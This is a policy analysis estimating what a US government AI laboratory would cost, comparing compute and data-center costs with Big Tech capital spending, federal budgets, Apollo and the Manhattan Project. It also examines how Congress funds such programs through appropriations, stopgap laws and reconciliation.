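| Target | Computing | Cost to build | Yearly cost if owned | Cost if rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP | None | None | $70–900 million, once |
| Research and training capacity | 2.5–3 GW | $80–115 billion | $18–26 billion | $33–39 billion a year |
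| All computing, including users | 5–6 GW | $160–230 billion | $35–51 billion | $65–78 billion a year |

The build figures use Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt, and the ownership figures use its $8.5 billion per gigawatt. At the price of Anthropic's recent deals, building would cost about a fifth more. The low ends assume that the power forecasts include cooling and other overhead, leaving five-sixths for computing hardware. The rental column uses OpenAI's $13 billion per gigawatt. Its total exceeds the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend because OpenAI will have its year-end capacity for only a small part of the year.

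Research staff would add several billion dollars a year to the totals in the second and third rows, since Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on costs other than compute in 2025, before much of its growth.

The prices in the table are for matching a company as it stands in December 2026, and nobody can build 5 GW by then. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, a state program that started operating at the end of 2027 would need $380 billion to $456 billion of data centers to match it fully, about twice the figure in the table.

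### Small training runs inside large laboratories

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This makes the first row of the table look more relevant. At rental prices, training one of these models cost Anthropic on the order of $100 million or less, unless its chips ran well below 40% utilization. Utilization could well be that low during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks, because the chips spend much of their time generating text.

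The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. A government that wanted to match the best model might therefore need much more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

But even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be a small part of Anthropic's spending. If the company spends about $24 billion a year on research and training compute, ten models at $70 million each would account for 3% of it. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on such compute in 2024, so they may take a smaller share of the budget now.

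A laboratory learns to train a strong model so cheaply through experiments, which use much of the remaining compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he still regards computing power as an important foundation for research. If he is right about efficiency, a state laboratory with 10²⁶ FLOP and ordinary methods would produce a weaker model than Claude. It would have to buy or hire the missing knowledge, rediscover it through its own experiments, or make up for it with a larger run.

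### Why catching up is cheap and keeping up is not

Matching a given model's capability gets cheaper as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computing needed to reach the same capability falls to about a sixth each year. If that trend continued and chip prices stayed the same, a model that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $12 million in a year and $2 million in two.

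Using a model of fixed ability gets cheaper even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

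The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors arrive. A state program that ran its own models would not pay that markup, so its costs might fall more slowly than the market price. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of about 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

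Still, costs are clearly falling, which makes a fixed target affordable for many governments. If serving a model as good as today's best costs $1 billion this year, it would cost about $77 million next year at the 13-fold rate. A follower can also wait for others to find out which ideas work.

A program that has to stay at the frontier cannot wait for prices to fall. It pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, and it serves (or at least tests) each new model when doing so costs the most. Cheaper computing does not lower its budget, because its rivals spend the same savings on more experiments and larger models. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling, even as the price of achieving any given benchmark score has collapsed. At OpenAI's rate, a $25 billion research budget would become $75 billion in a year and $225 billion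 in two.

That pace probably cannot last. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and grew a third faster than everyone else each year, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch's *AI scaling* estimates that new computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, and sustaining the laboratories' fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually. The frontier might then move more slowly, but a state program would be trying to match companies that already had most of the world's chips.

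## How large is that next to private AI spending, federal budgets and past state projects?

Building the research and training capacity of a leading laboratory would cost $80 billion to $115 billion, or 0.25% to 0.36% of US GDP. As a share of GDP, that is slightly less than the United States spent on the Apollo program in its peak year. The dollar amount is also less than each of the four largest technology companies plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

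Comparisons like these depend heavily on the measure, and the main ones are inflation-adjusted dollars, share of GDP and share of federal outlays. Berg and Ho's figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion in 2025, which would reach about $32 trillion in 2026 with 5% growth (including inflation). *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office figure of $6.8 trillion in outlays for the first 11 months of the fiscal year, which ended in September. If outlays in the last month were average, the full-year total was about $7.4 trillion.

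On those totals, 0.1% of GDP is $32 billion and 1% of federal outlays is $74 billion. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion by Epoch AI's figure, which is 0.12% of GDP or 0.5% of outlays.

### What the largest technology companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of their quarterly results (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

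| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Plan as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The last column only gives a sense of scale. The companies build all over the world, and they import much of the equipment they install in the United States, so this spending doesn't add 2.3% to US GDP. If only half of the spending took place in the United States, that half would still equal 1.1% of GDP, nearly three times Apollo's peak share.

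Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Alphabet, by contrast, told investors that the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI, and that about 65% of that infrastructure spending went on servers and networking.

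The total leaves out AI spending by Oracle, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies, and it may not include everything the four companies rent. Meta, for example, has a 20% stake in data centers in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will pay to lease them once they open. So $730 billion is a reasonable estimate of the scale of private AI investment, but the actual figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

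Spending has also risen unusually fast. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their annual spending has grown by roughly $480 billion in two years, an increase equal to 1.5% of today's GDP. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet alone expects to go from about $200 billion this year to $300 billion next year.

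The companies are running short of spare cash to pay for this. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reported a 12-month outflow of $42.4 billion, mainly because its purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion. Meta's third-quarter free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Microsoft is the exception and expects to remain cash-positive through its 2027 fiscal year, Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

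Alphabet is selling debt and shares to help fund its capital spending. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter, while its capital spending was $51.4 billion. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Its operating income still rose 30%. Rijo calculates that changes in inventory, tax payments and other short-term items worsened cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier, and that free cash flow would have been positive without that change.

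Still, the largest companies now depend more on lenders and shareholders to keep expanding. If those investors provided less money, the companies would probably slow down, which would make it easier for a state program to catch up.

### How it compares with the federal budget

The US federal deficit rose by $217 billion to $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, and federal debt is above $40 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The government borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent that year. Berg and Ho's program, at $244 billion a year, would have raised the deficit by 12%. Building research capacity over two years would have raised it by 2% to 3% a year.

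The defense budget is a closer comparison, since the US-China Commission wanted the secretary of defense involved. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* describes a House committee bill that would have provided $831.5 billion for fiscal 2026. The four technology companies plan to spend nearly nine-tenths of that amount. In its request, the Pentagon also counted on $113.3 billion from a budget law passed in 2025. Adding that to the House bill gives about $945 billion.

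Defense is the largest part of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. The rest of the budget is mostly interest and programs such as Social Security and Medicare, which continue without an annual vote. The Congressional Budget Office put discretionary outlays at about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2024. Federal research and development in all fields, including medicine and weapons, has recently cost around $200 billion a year.

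| Spending | Amount | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal discretionary outlays (fiscal 2024) | $1.8 trillion | 6% | 27% |
| Defense, House bill for fiscal 2026 | $831.5 billion | 2.6% | 11% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% | Equal to 10% |
| Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized program, per year | $244 billion | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Federal research and development, recent years | About $200 billion | 0.6% | 3% |
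| All of a leading laboratory's computing, to build | $160–230 billion | 0.5–0.7% | 2.2–3.1% |
| Research and training capacity only, to build | $80–115 billion | 0.25–0.36% | 1.1–1.6% |
| One gigawatt, to build | $38 billion | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| One training run, at most | $0.9 billion | 0.003% | 0.01% |

A single training run would be a small item in the federal budget, but research and training capacity, once built, would cost $18 billion to $26 billion a year to own, about a tenth of what the government spends on all research and development. To match all of a leading laboratory's computing, construction alone would cost roughly a full year of the federal research budget.

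### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The standard comparison of the Manhattan Project and Apollo is CRS's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In the money of the time, the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 and Apollo cost $19.4 billion from fiscal 1960 to 1973, or $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by a little over half since 2008, so these are about $34 billion and $150 billion today.

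Adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost slightly less than one gigawatt of data center capacity, and Apollo cost about as much as four gigawatts. Alphabet will spend more this year than Apollo cost. The four technology companies spent more in the third quarter than the two projects cost combined.

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) gives a similar figure for the Manhattan Project, $36 billion, but puts Apollo at $250 billion to $300 billion. Part of the difference is probably scope. Broader counts start from about $26 billion before inflation adjustment because they include more of NASA's facilities and overhead. Some also adjust for inflation with an aerospace price index, which has risen faster than general prices.

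Apollo's budget grew quickly and then shrank almost as fast. The funding figures below are NASA's. The shares are approximate because they use later estimates of each fiscal year's GDP and total outlays.

| Fiscal year | Apollo funding | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $0.2 billion | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1963 | $0.6 billion | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| 1964 | $2.3 billion | 1.9% | 0.34% |
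| 1965 | $2.6 billion | 2.2% | 0.37% |
| 1966 | $3.0 billion | 2.2% | 0.38% |
| 1967 | $2.9 billion | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| 1968 | $2.6 billion | 1.4% | 0.28% |
| 1969 | $2.0 billion | 1.1% | 0.21% |
| 1970 | $1.7 billion | 0.9% | 0.16% |
| 1971 | $0.9 billion | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 1972 | $0.6 billion | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 1973 | $0.1 billion | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01% |

Apollo's yearly shares of GDP add up to about 2.35%. A program that took the same share of today's economy each year would cost about $750 billion, five times Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. Relative to the economy, Berg and Ho's $732 billion program would therefore cost about as much as all of Apollo, but over three years instead of 14.

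The Manhattan Project was shorter and more concentrated. CRS puts its peak at 1% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, and dates that peak to 1946. The two shares can't both be right for that year, because they imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP. It was that high in fiscal 1944 and 1945 but had fallen to about a quarter by 1946. If the peak came in 1944 or 1945, the project spent around $0.9 billion that year, or two-fifths of its total cost.

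### Why sources disagree about Apollo's peak

CRS puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP and 2.2% of federal outlays, but Berg and Ho use 0.8% of GDP, and many accounts of the space race say Apollo took more than 4% of the federal budget. The higher figures include all of NASA's spending, which also paid for the Gemini missions, satellites and probes to other planets.

CRS puts fiscal 1966 funding at $3.0 billion for Apollo and $4.5 billion for NASA as a whole. That difference explains only part of the gap, since raising 0.4% of GDP by half gives only 0.6%. The rest comes from how people count NASA's budget, as the $4.5 billion probably covers only its research and development account and leaves out most staff and construction. NASA's total outlays that year were about $5.9 billion, or nearly 0.8% of GDP and 4.4% of federal outlays.

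Either figure can be correct. The lower one is better for the cost of a single project with a defined goal, and the higher one for a program that also has to support a wider agency. A state AI program might be the second kind if it also paid for safety research and power plants.

### Two other federal programs

Federal energy research cost more than Apollo in total but never took as large a share of the budget. CRS counts $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) of federal spending on energy technology from 1974 to 2008. At its peak in 1980, that spending was only 0.5% of federal outlays and 0.1% of GDP. The government can therefore bear a large total cost quite easily if it spreads the spending over 35 years. A program meant to catch up with the AI companies can't spread its spending over that long, because its chips would be obsolete well before the end.

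The Interstate Highway System was initially planned at about the same scale as Apollo. In 1956, Congress authorized about $25 billion in federal money over 13 years, an average of $1.9 billion a year. That was about 0.4% of GDP and 2.5% of federal outlays in fiscal 1957, the program's first year. These percentages are based on the planned average, not peak spending, and actual spending started lower and grew. The highways also lasted for decades, far longer than AI chips do.

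### The same peaks in today's economy

The table converts each project's shares into 2026 dollars. Its last column shows how many gigawatts of data center capacity the two amounts would buy at $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Program | Peak share of GDP | In today's GDP | Peak share of outlays | In today's outlays | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $128 billion | 1.0% | $74 billion | 1.9–3.4 |
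| Apollo alone | 0.4% | $128 billion | 2.2% | $163 billion | 3.4–4.3 |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.8% | $256 billion | 4.4% | $326 billion | 6.7–8.6 |
| Interstate highways, planned average | 0.4% | $128 billion | 2.5% | $185 billion | 3.4–4.9 |
| Energy research | 0.1% | $32 billion | 0.5% | $37 billion | 0.8–1.0 |

The shares are rounded, so 0.4% of GDP could mean anything from $112 billion to $144 billion. The two measures give quite different answers for the Manhattan Project because wartime federal spending was so high that the bomb took only a small part of it. Apollo's share of federal outlays converts into more money today than its share of GDP does, because federal spending has risen from roughly 17% of GDP in 1966 to about 23% now.

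Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend more in 2026 than a peak year of Apollo would cost today. Amazon, the largest private spender, plans to spend $220 billion, 1.7 times the Apollo figure. NASA's entire budget at its peak would be $256 billion today, which is more than Amazon's but little more than a third of the four companies' combined spending.

One year of spending at $128 billion would pay for the research capacity of a leading laboratory, with some money left over. Building that capacity over two years would take 0.13% to 0.18% of GDP a year, less than half of Apollo's peak share. Matching all of the laboratory's computing would take between one and two years of spending at Apollo's peak level.

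Staying at the frontier would be harder to afford. If a $25 billion research budget grew at OpenAI's rate, it would reach about 0.7% of GDP in two years, close to NASA's entire share in 1966. A year later it would reach about 2%, far above any of the peacetime precedents. Apollo's costs began to fall in 1967, two years before the first landing, once most of the development was done. A program that had to keep up with private companies would have no similar point after which its costs fell.

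Measuring Apollo as a share of total outlays also makes it look easier to repeat than it would be. In 1966, about two-thirds of federal spending was discretionary, meaning that Congress allocated it each year, and Apollo took around 3% of that money. Today, $128 billion would take about 7% of discretionary spending. To pay for it without cutting other discretionary programs, Congress would have to borrow more, raise taxes or change programs such as Medicare that normally continue without a vote.

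### What a share of GDP leaves out

A program's share of GDP is a good guide to whether a country can afford it. If a program takes 0.4% of GDP, the country gives up $1 of every $250 it produces, whether the money comes from taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere. The United States has spent that share on a program several times, including during World War II, when government spending was already more than 40% of GDP.

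However, GDP includes haircuts, rent and hospital care as well as computer chips, and a government can't quickly shift production from one to another. It could have $128 billion and still be unable to buy 3.4 gigawatts of data center capacity. The Interstate program was easier to supply because it mostly needed concrete, steel and construction workers, which thousands of American firms could provide, while far fewer companies make advanced chips.

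The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had little private competition for what they were building. CRS points out that the government was the customer for both. No company wanted a uranium enrichment plant on that scale in 1944 or was buying moon rockets in 1966. Today, a state program with $128 billion to spend in a year would enter a market where four companies together already spend nearly six times as much. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

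Even the companies can't always spend what they have budgeted. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. According to TechRadar, the head of ABB, which makes electrical equipment, told Reuters that there were not enough people and resources to build everything companies had planned.

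## Would Congress fund it year after year?

Congress often authorizes far more for science programs than it later appropriates, and a publicly funded AI program that relied on annual funding would probably have the same problem. The program could not start under the stopgap funding law now in force without a special exception. Congress has been more reliable when it authorized a program and appropriated the money in the same law, as it did for chip factories in 2022.

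### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directly provided about $53 billion for chipmaking and chip research, so agencies could commit that money without another vote. It only authorized most of the rest, as the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, explained. The largest authorizations went to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees ten national laboratories.

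| Fiscal year | NSF, authorized | NSF, appropriated | Office of Science, authorized | Office of Science, appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | $8.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | $9.5 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | $10.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
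| Four years | $62.1 billion | $36.7 billion | $39.0 billion | $33.0 billion |

The NSF figures come from *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and, for 2026, from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF's 2023 total includes $1.04 billion of one-time money. For the Office of Science, PolicyRisk's *§18655 Authorization of Appropriations* gives the amounts authorized in the statute. The 2023 appropriation comes from the American Institute of Physics, and the 2024 appropriation from the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. Granted AI's *Congress Signs FY2026 Science Spending, Rejects Sweeping Cuts* puts 2026 at $8.4 billion, a 2% increase, which implies that 2025 was about the same as 2024.

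Over the four years, NSF received 59% of what the act authorized and the Office of Science received 85%. NSF's share fell from 83% in 2023 to 49% in 2026 because the authorized amounts kept rising while its budget stayed nearly flat.

A new program could easily do worse than 59%, because both agencies had large budgets before the act and Congress mostly continued them. If NSF had stayed at its 2022 level of $8.8 billion, it would have received $35.4 billion over the four years. The act authorized $26.7 billion more than that. Congress provided $1.4 billion of that increase, or 5%, and most of it was the one-time money from 2023. By the same calculation, the Office of Science received about a third of its authorized increase.

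By April 2024, the CHIPS and Science Act's new regional technology hubs had received 5% of their $10 billion authorization, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. A state AI program would also have no existing budget to continue, so that 5% and the one-third may be better guides to its funding.

One reason for the gap is that the committees that authorize spending don't have to find the money. Separate appropriations committees do that, and they must divide a limited total among many agencies. NSF, for example, shares its annual spending bill with NASA and the FBI. In June 2023, less than a year after the act passed, a deal to raise the federal debt limit froze nondefense discretionary spending for 2024 and held its growth to 1% for 2025.

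Earlier laws, passed in 2002, 2007 and 2010, also authorized large increases for NSF, and Congress appropriated less than the authorized amounts under all three. The 2002 law authorized $9.8 billion for fiscal 2007, but Congress appropriated $5.9 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, after inflation, NSF's 2025 budget was only $195 million larger than its 2003 budget.

Authorizations still have some effect. The American Physical Society's *US Science Budgets for 2023 Fall Short of CHIPS Act Ambitions* credits the act with influencing that year's budget, in which Congress gave NSF its extra $1 billion. But the chip subsidies did much better. In fiscal 2023, the Commerce Department's standards agency received $7 billion of chip money that the act had already provided. FAS's *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* reports that Congress gave the act's three main research agencies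 $2.7 billion less that year than it had authorized.

### Losses after the appropriation

An agency can also fail to spend money that Congress has appropriated. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NSF also reportedly lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025, which leaves fewer people to review proposals and sign contracts.

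A president can sometimes stop the spending altogether through a "pocket rescission", which means asking Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires while the request is pending. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, wanted limits on this practice in the latest stopgap law, but the Senate's version left them out, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

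Agencies pay slowly even when they are willing to fund a project. The Commerce Department pays out chip subsidies in stages, as companies meet construction and production targets. An AI program would probably pay its data center builders the same way.

### What a stopgap law would do to a new program

If Congress hasn't finished its 12 annual appropriations bills when the federal fiscal year begins on October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. Congress funded agencies this way for all of fiscal 2025.

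President Trump signed the current continuing resolution on September 2, 2026, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House. Smith (2026) explains in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* that it holds most programs at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11. Agencies cannot start any project that had no money in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon also cannot begin producing new items, raise production rates beyond what its 2026 funds can sustain, or make certain new multiyear purchases.

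These rules would stop a state AI program from starting, and similar rules in later years would stop it from growing. Suppose a program spent $25 billion in its first year and planned to triple that to $75 billion in its second, matching OpenAI's recent rate of growth. If a stopgap covered the first six months of the second year, the program would have about $12.5 billion for those months instead of $37.5 billion.

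Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, into stopgap funding laws. The September law lets the Pentagon spend up to $2.85 billion on national security systems. In November the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programs in the next stopgap (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). An AI program could start this way if both parties agreed, although it would need far more money than most of those exceptions.

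Another stopgap now looks likely. By November 30, neither chamber had finished the 12 bills, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers expected an extension to February or March. The main dispute is whether to bar the use of new money for offensive operations in the war with Iran, as Democrats want. As of December 4, Senate leaders had not released a bill, according to Henderson (2026), in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*. A day later, ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026) still described a shutdown as possible. It would be the third of the year, after one that ended on February 3 and another that left the Department of Homeland Security without regular funding from February 14 to April 30.

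The White House has reportedly suggested that the next stopgap run to the end of March. If it does, half the fiscal year will have passed before a new program can begin through the usual process. That is a serious delay given how fast the largest data centers have been growing.

### What the government now commits to AI

The most prominent federal AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the effort to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through an AI platform for researchers. The program had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Kratsios announced that agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

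Most of the $5 billion appears to be redirected. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. A 2025 budget law provided some new money for related work, giving the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million to use AI in national security. It isn't clear whether the $5 billion includes these sums.

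Eleven partner companies have added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The credits let researchers use the companies' machines, but they can't be used to pay salaries or build a government data center.

The Genesis Mission is a program for using AI in science, and its $5 billion budget is much too small for a frontier laboratory. If the agencies spent all of it on data centers, they could build about 0.13 GW of capacity. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend $5 billion on capital projects in a little over two days.

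The cuts to research funding are proposed, not enacted. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $3.96 billion for NSF, which is 55% less than in 2026 and 79% less than the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion instead, a 20% cut, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The administration made a similar request for 2026, and Congress gave NSF more than twice the requested amount. The mechanical engineers' society ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* takes that outcome as a sign of lasting bipartisan support for research. Congress seems much more willing to protect an existing science budget than to expand it.

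### Ways around the yearly vote

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A reconciliation bill, which changes taxes and spending under special budget rules, needs only a simple majority, so one party can often pass it alone. Such a bill can provide large sums quickly. The Democrats' Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 gave the Office of Science a one-time $1.55 billion, according to AIP, about twice the office's shortfall for 2023.

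A program started with one-time money can stall when that money runs out. Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense program, began production with money from the Republicans' 2025 reconciliation law, and the White House now says production can't continue unless the next stopgap spending bill includes another $5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports that the Pentagon's entire 2026 research request, $112.9 billion, also relied on $37.1 billion of supplemental money, without which research funding would have fallen by 18%.

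Congress can also fund a program for more than one year at a time. A multiyear appropriation gives an agency more than a year to commit its money. For example, the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), part of its 2027 budget request, would give NSF until September 2028 to commit $3.4 billion for research, with no deadline for up to $500 million of it. In an advance appropriation, Congress approves money now that becomes available in a later year. The 2022 act funded the chip subsidies this way, with installments through fiscal 2026. A later Congress can repeal either kind only by passing a new law, whereas it can end an annually funded program by doing nothing.

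Multiyear contracts, which the US-China Commission wanted, can also protect a program because they can include a charge if the government pulls out. The White House warns that the Army and Navy could owe up to $4.4 billion if Congress doesn't fund Tomahawk missile production by June 2027. A cancellation charge makes a program more expensive to abandon, but taxpayers pay it if Congress abandons the program anyway.

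Emergency supplementals are extra appropriations outside the regular bills, and Congress usually passes them after a shock. During the 2009 recession, one gave NSF $3.0 billion on top of its regular $6.5 billion. The money often doesn't recur. When Congress did not repeat NSF's 2023 supplemental, the agency's total budget fell by more than $800 million in a year. The emergency label can also put the money at risk. In March 2025 President Trump canceled $234 million that Congress had designated as emergency money for NSF construction, arguing that there was no real emergency.

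Classifying the budget would limit how many members of Congress know what they are voting for. During World War II, the War Department hid the Manhattan Project's money in broader Army accounts, and only a few congressional leaders knew its purpose. Today the government publishes the total of its intelligence budgets, recently around $100 billion a year, but few details. A leading laboratory's research and training capacity would cost $18 billion to $26 billion a year, which would be hard to fit into those budgets unnoticed, and gigawatt data centers are also hard to hide. Congress would still have to vote on the classified money every year, so secrecy would do more to reduce public opposition than to secure the funding.

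### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, while President Trump remains in office. Neither party could then pass a reconciliation bill alone, because Democrats would need the president's signature and Republicans would lack the votes. A large AI program would therefore need support from both parties.

There are good reasons to think it could get that support. The bipartisan US-China Commission recommended its program unanimously. The CHIPS and Science Act passed the Senate 64–33, with 17 Republican votes, largely because of worries about China and the supply of chips. The parties can also agree on defense money during a bitter dispute. In the current talks, Democrats have offered billions of dollars to rebuild the Pentagon's weapons stocks in return for limits on the Iran war, according to *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts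 Iran War* (Rainey, 2026).

The same talks suggest that a Democratic Congress would attach conditions to AI funding, especially for a Pentagon-run program. Representative Rosa DeLauro, who is likely to lead the House Appropriations Committee, wants limits on the war but doesn't support a government shutdown to get them. She might be similarly pragmatic about AI, but a program that the president wants and Congress distrusts could take months to negotiate.

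The federal deficit is already about $2 trillion, and members of both parties have promised to reduce it. Data centers are unpopular in many places where companies want to build them, often because residents expect higher electricity bills, so members of Congress could find it difficult to vote for more. Supporters would also have to explain why taxpayers should pay for something that companies are building with private money.

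Public concern about AI could help or hurt the program's funding. Some voters who distrust AI companies might prefer a program that answers to elected officials. Others don't want anyone to build more powerful systems, so they would have no reason to prefer a public laboratory.

Congress can sustain a surge in funding for several years when both parties want it. Between fiscal 1998 and 2003, it roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, and then let the budget stagnate. A public AGI program that kept up with the leading AI companies would have to grow much faster than the NIH did in those years.

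## Could it be financed outside annual appropriations?

The program could be financed only partly outside annual appropriations. A government could use loans, guarantees, foreign investment and leases to get power plants and data center buildings for little money up front. These tools suit AI chips less well, because chips become obsolete before a borrower could repay a long loan. The tools don't help with researchers' salaries. Most of them need some money from Congress, though Congress can sometimes provide it once instead of every year.

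| Tool | Who puts up the money | Who bears the loss | What the US budget counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal loan | The Treasury | Taxpayers | Expected cost over the life of the loan |
| Federal guarantee | Private lenders | Taxpayers, up to the guaranteed amount | Expected cost over the life of the guarantee |
| Government shareholding | A federal agency | Taxpayers | Usually the full price |
| Tax write-off for equipment | The private owner | The private owner | Tax revenue lost or delayed |
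| Japan's investment pledge | Japanese state lenders and banks they back | Mostly Japan | Almost nothing |
| Long lease or purchase promise | A private builder and its lenders | Depends on the contract | Anything from one year's payments to the whole value |

### How the budget counts a loan

The federal budget used to count loans and guarantees on a cash basis, so a loan looked as expensive as a grant in the year an agency made it, and a guarantee looked free until the borrower defaulted. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 made the budget measure both the same way, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* (2022). An agency now estimates what it will lose over the life of the loan or guarantee, and the budget records that loss, called the subsidy cost, when the agency extends the credit.

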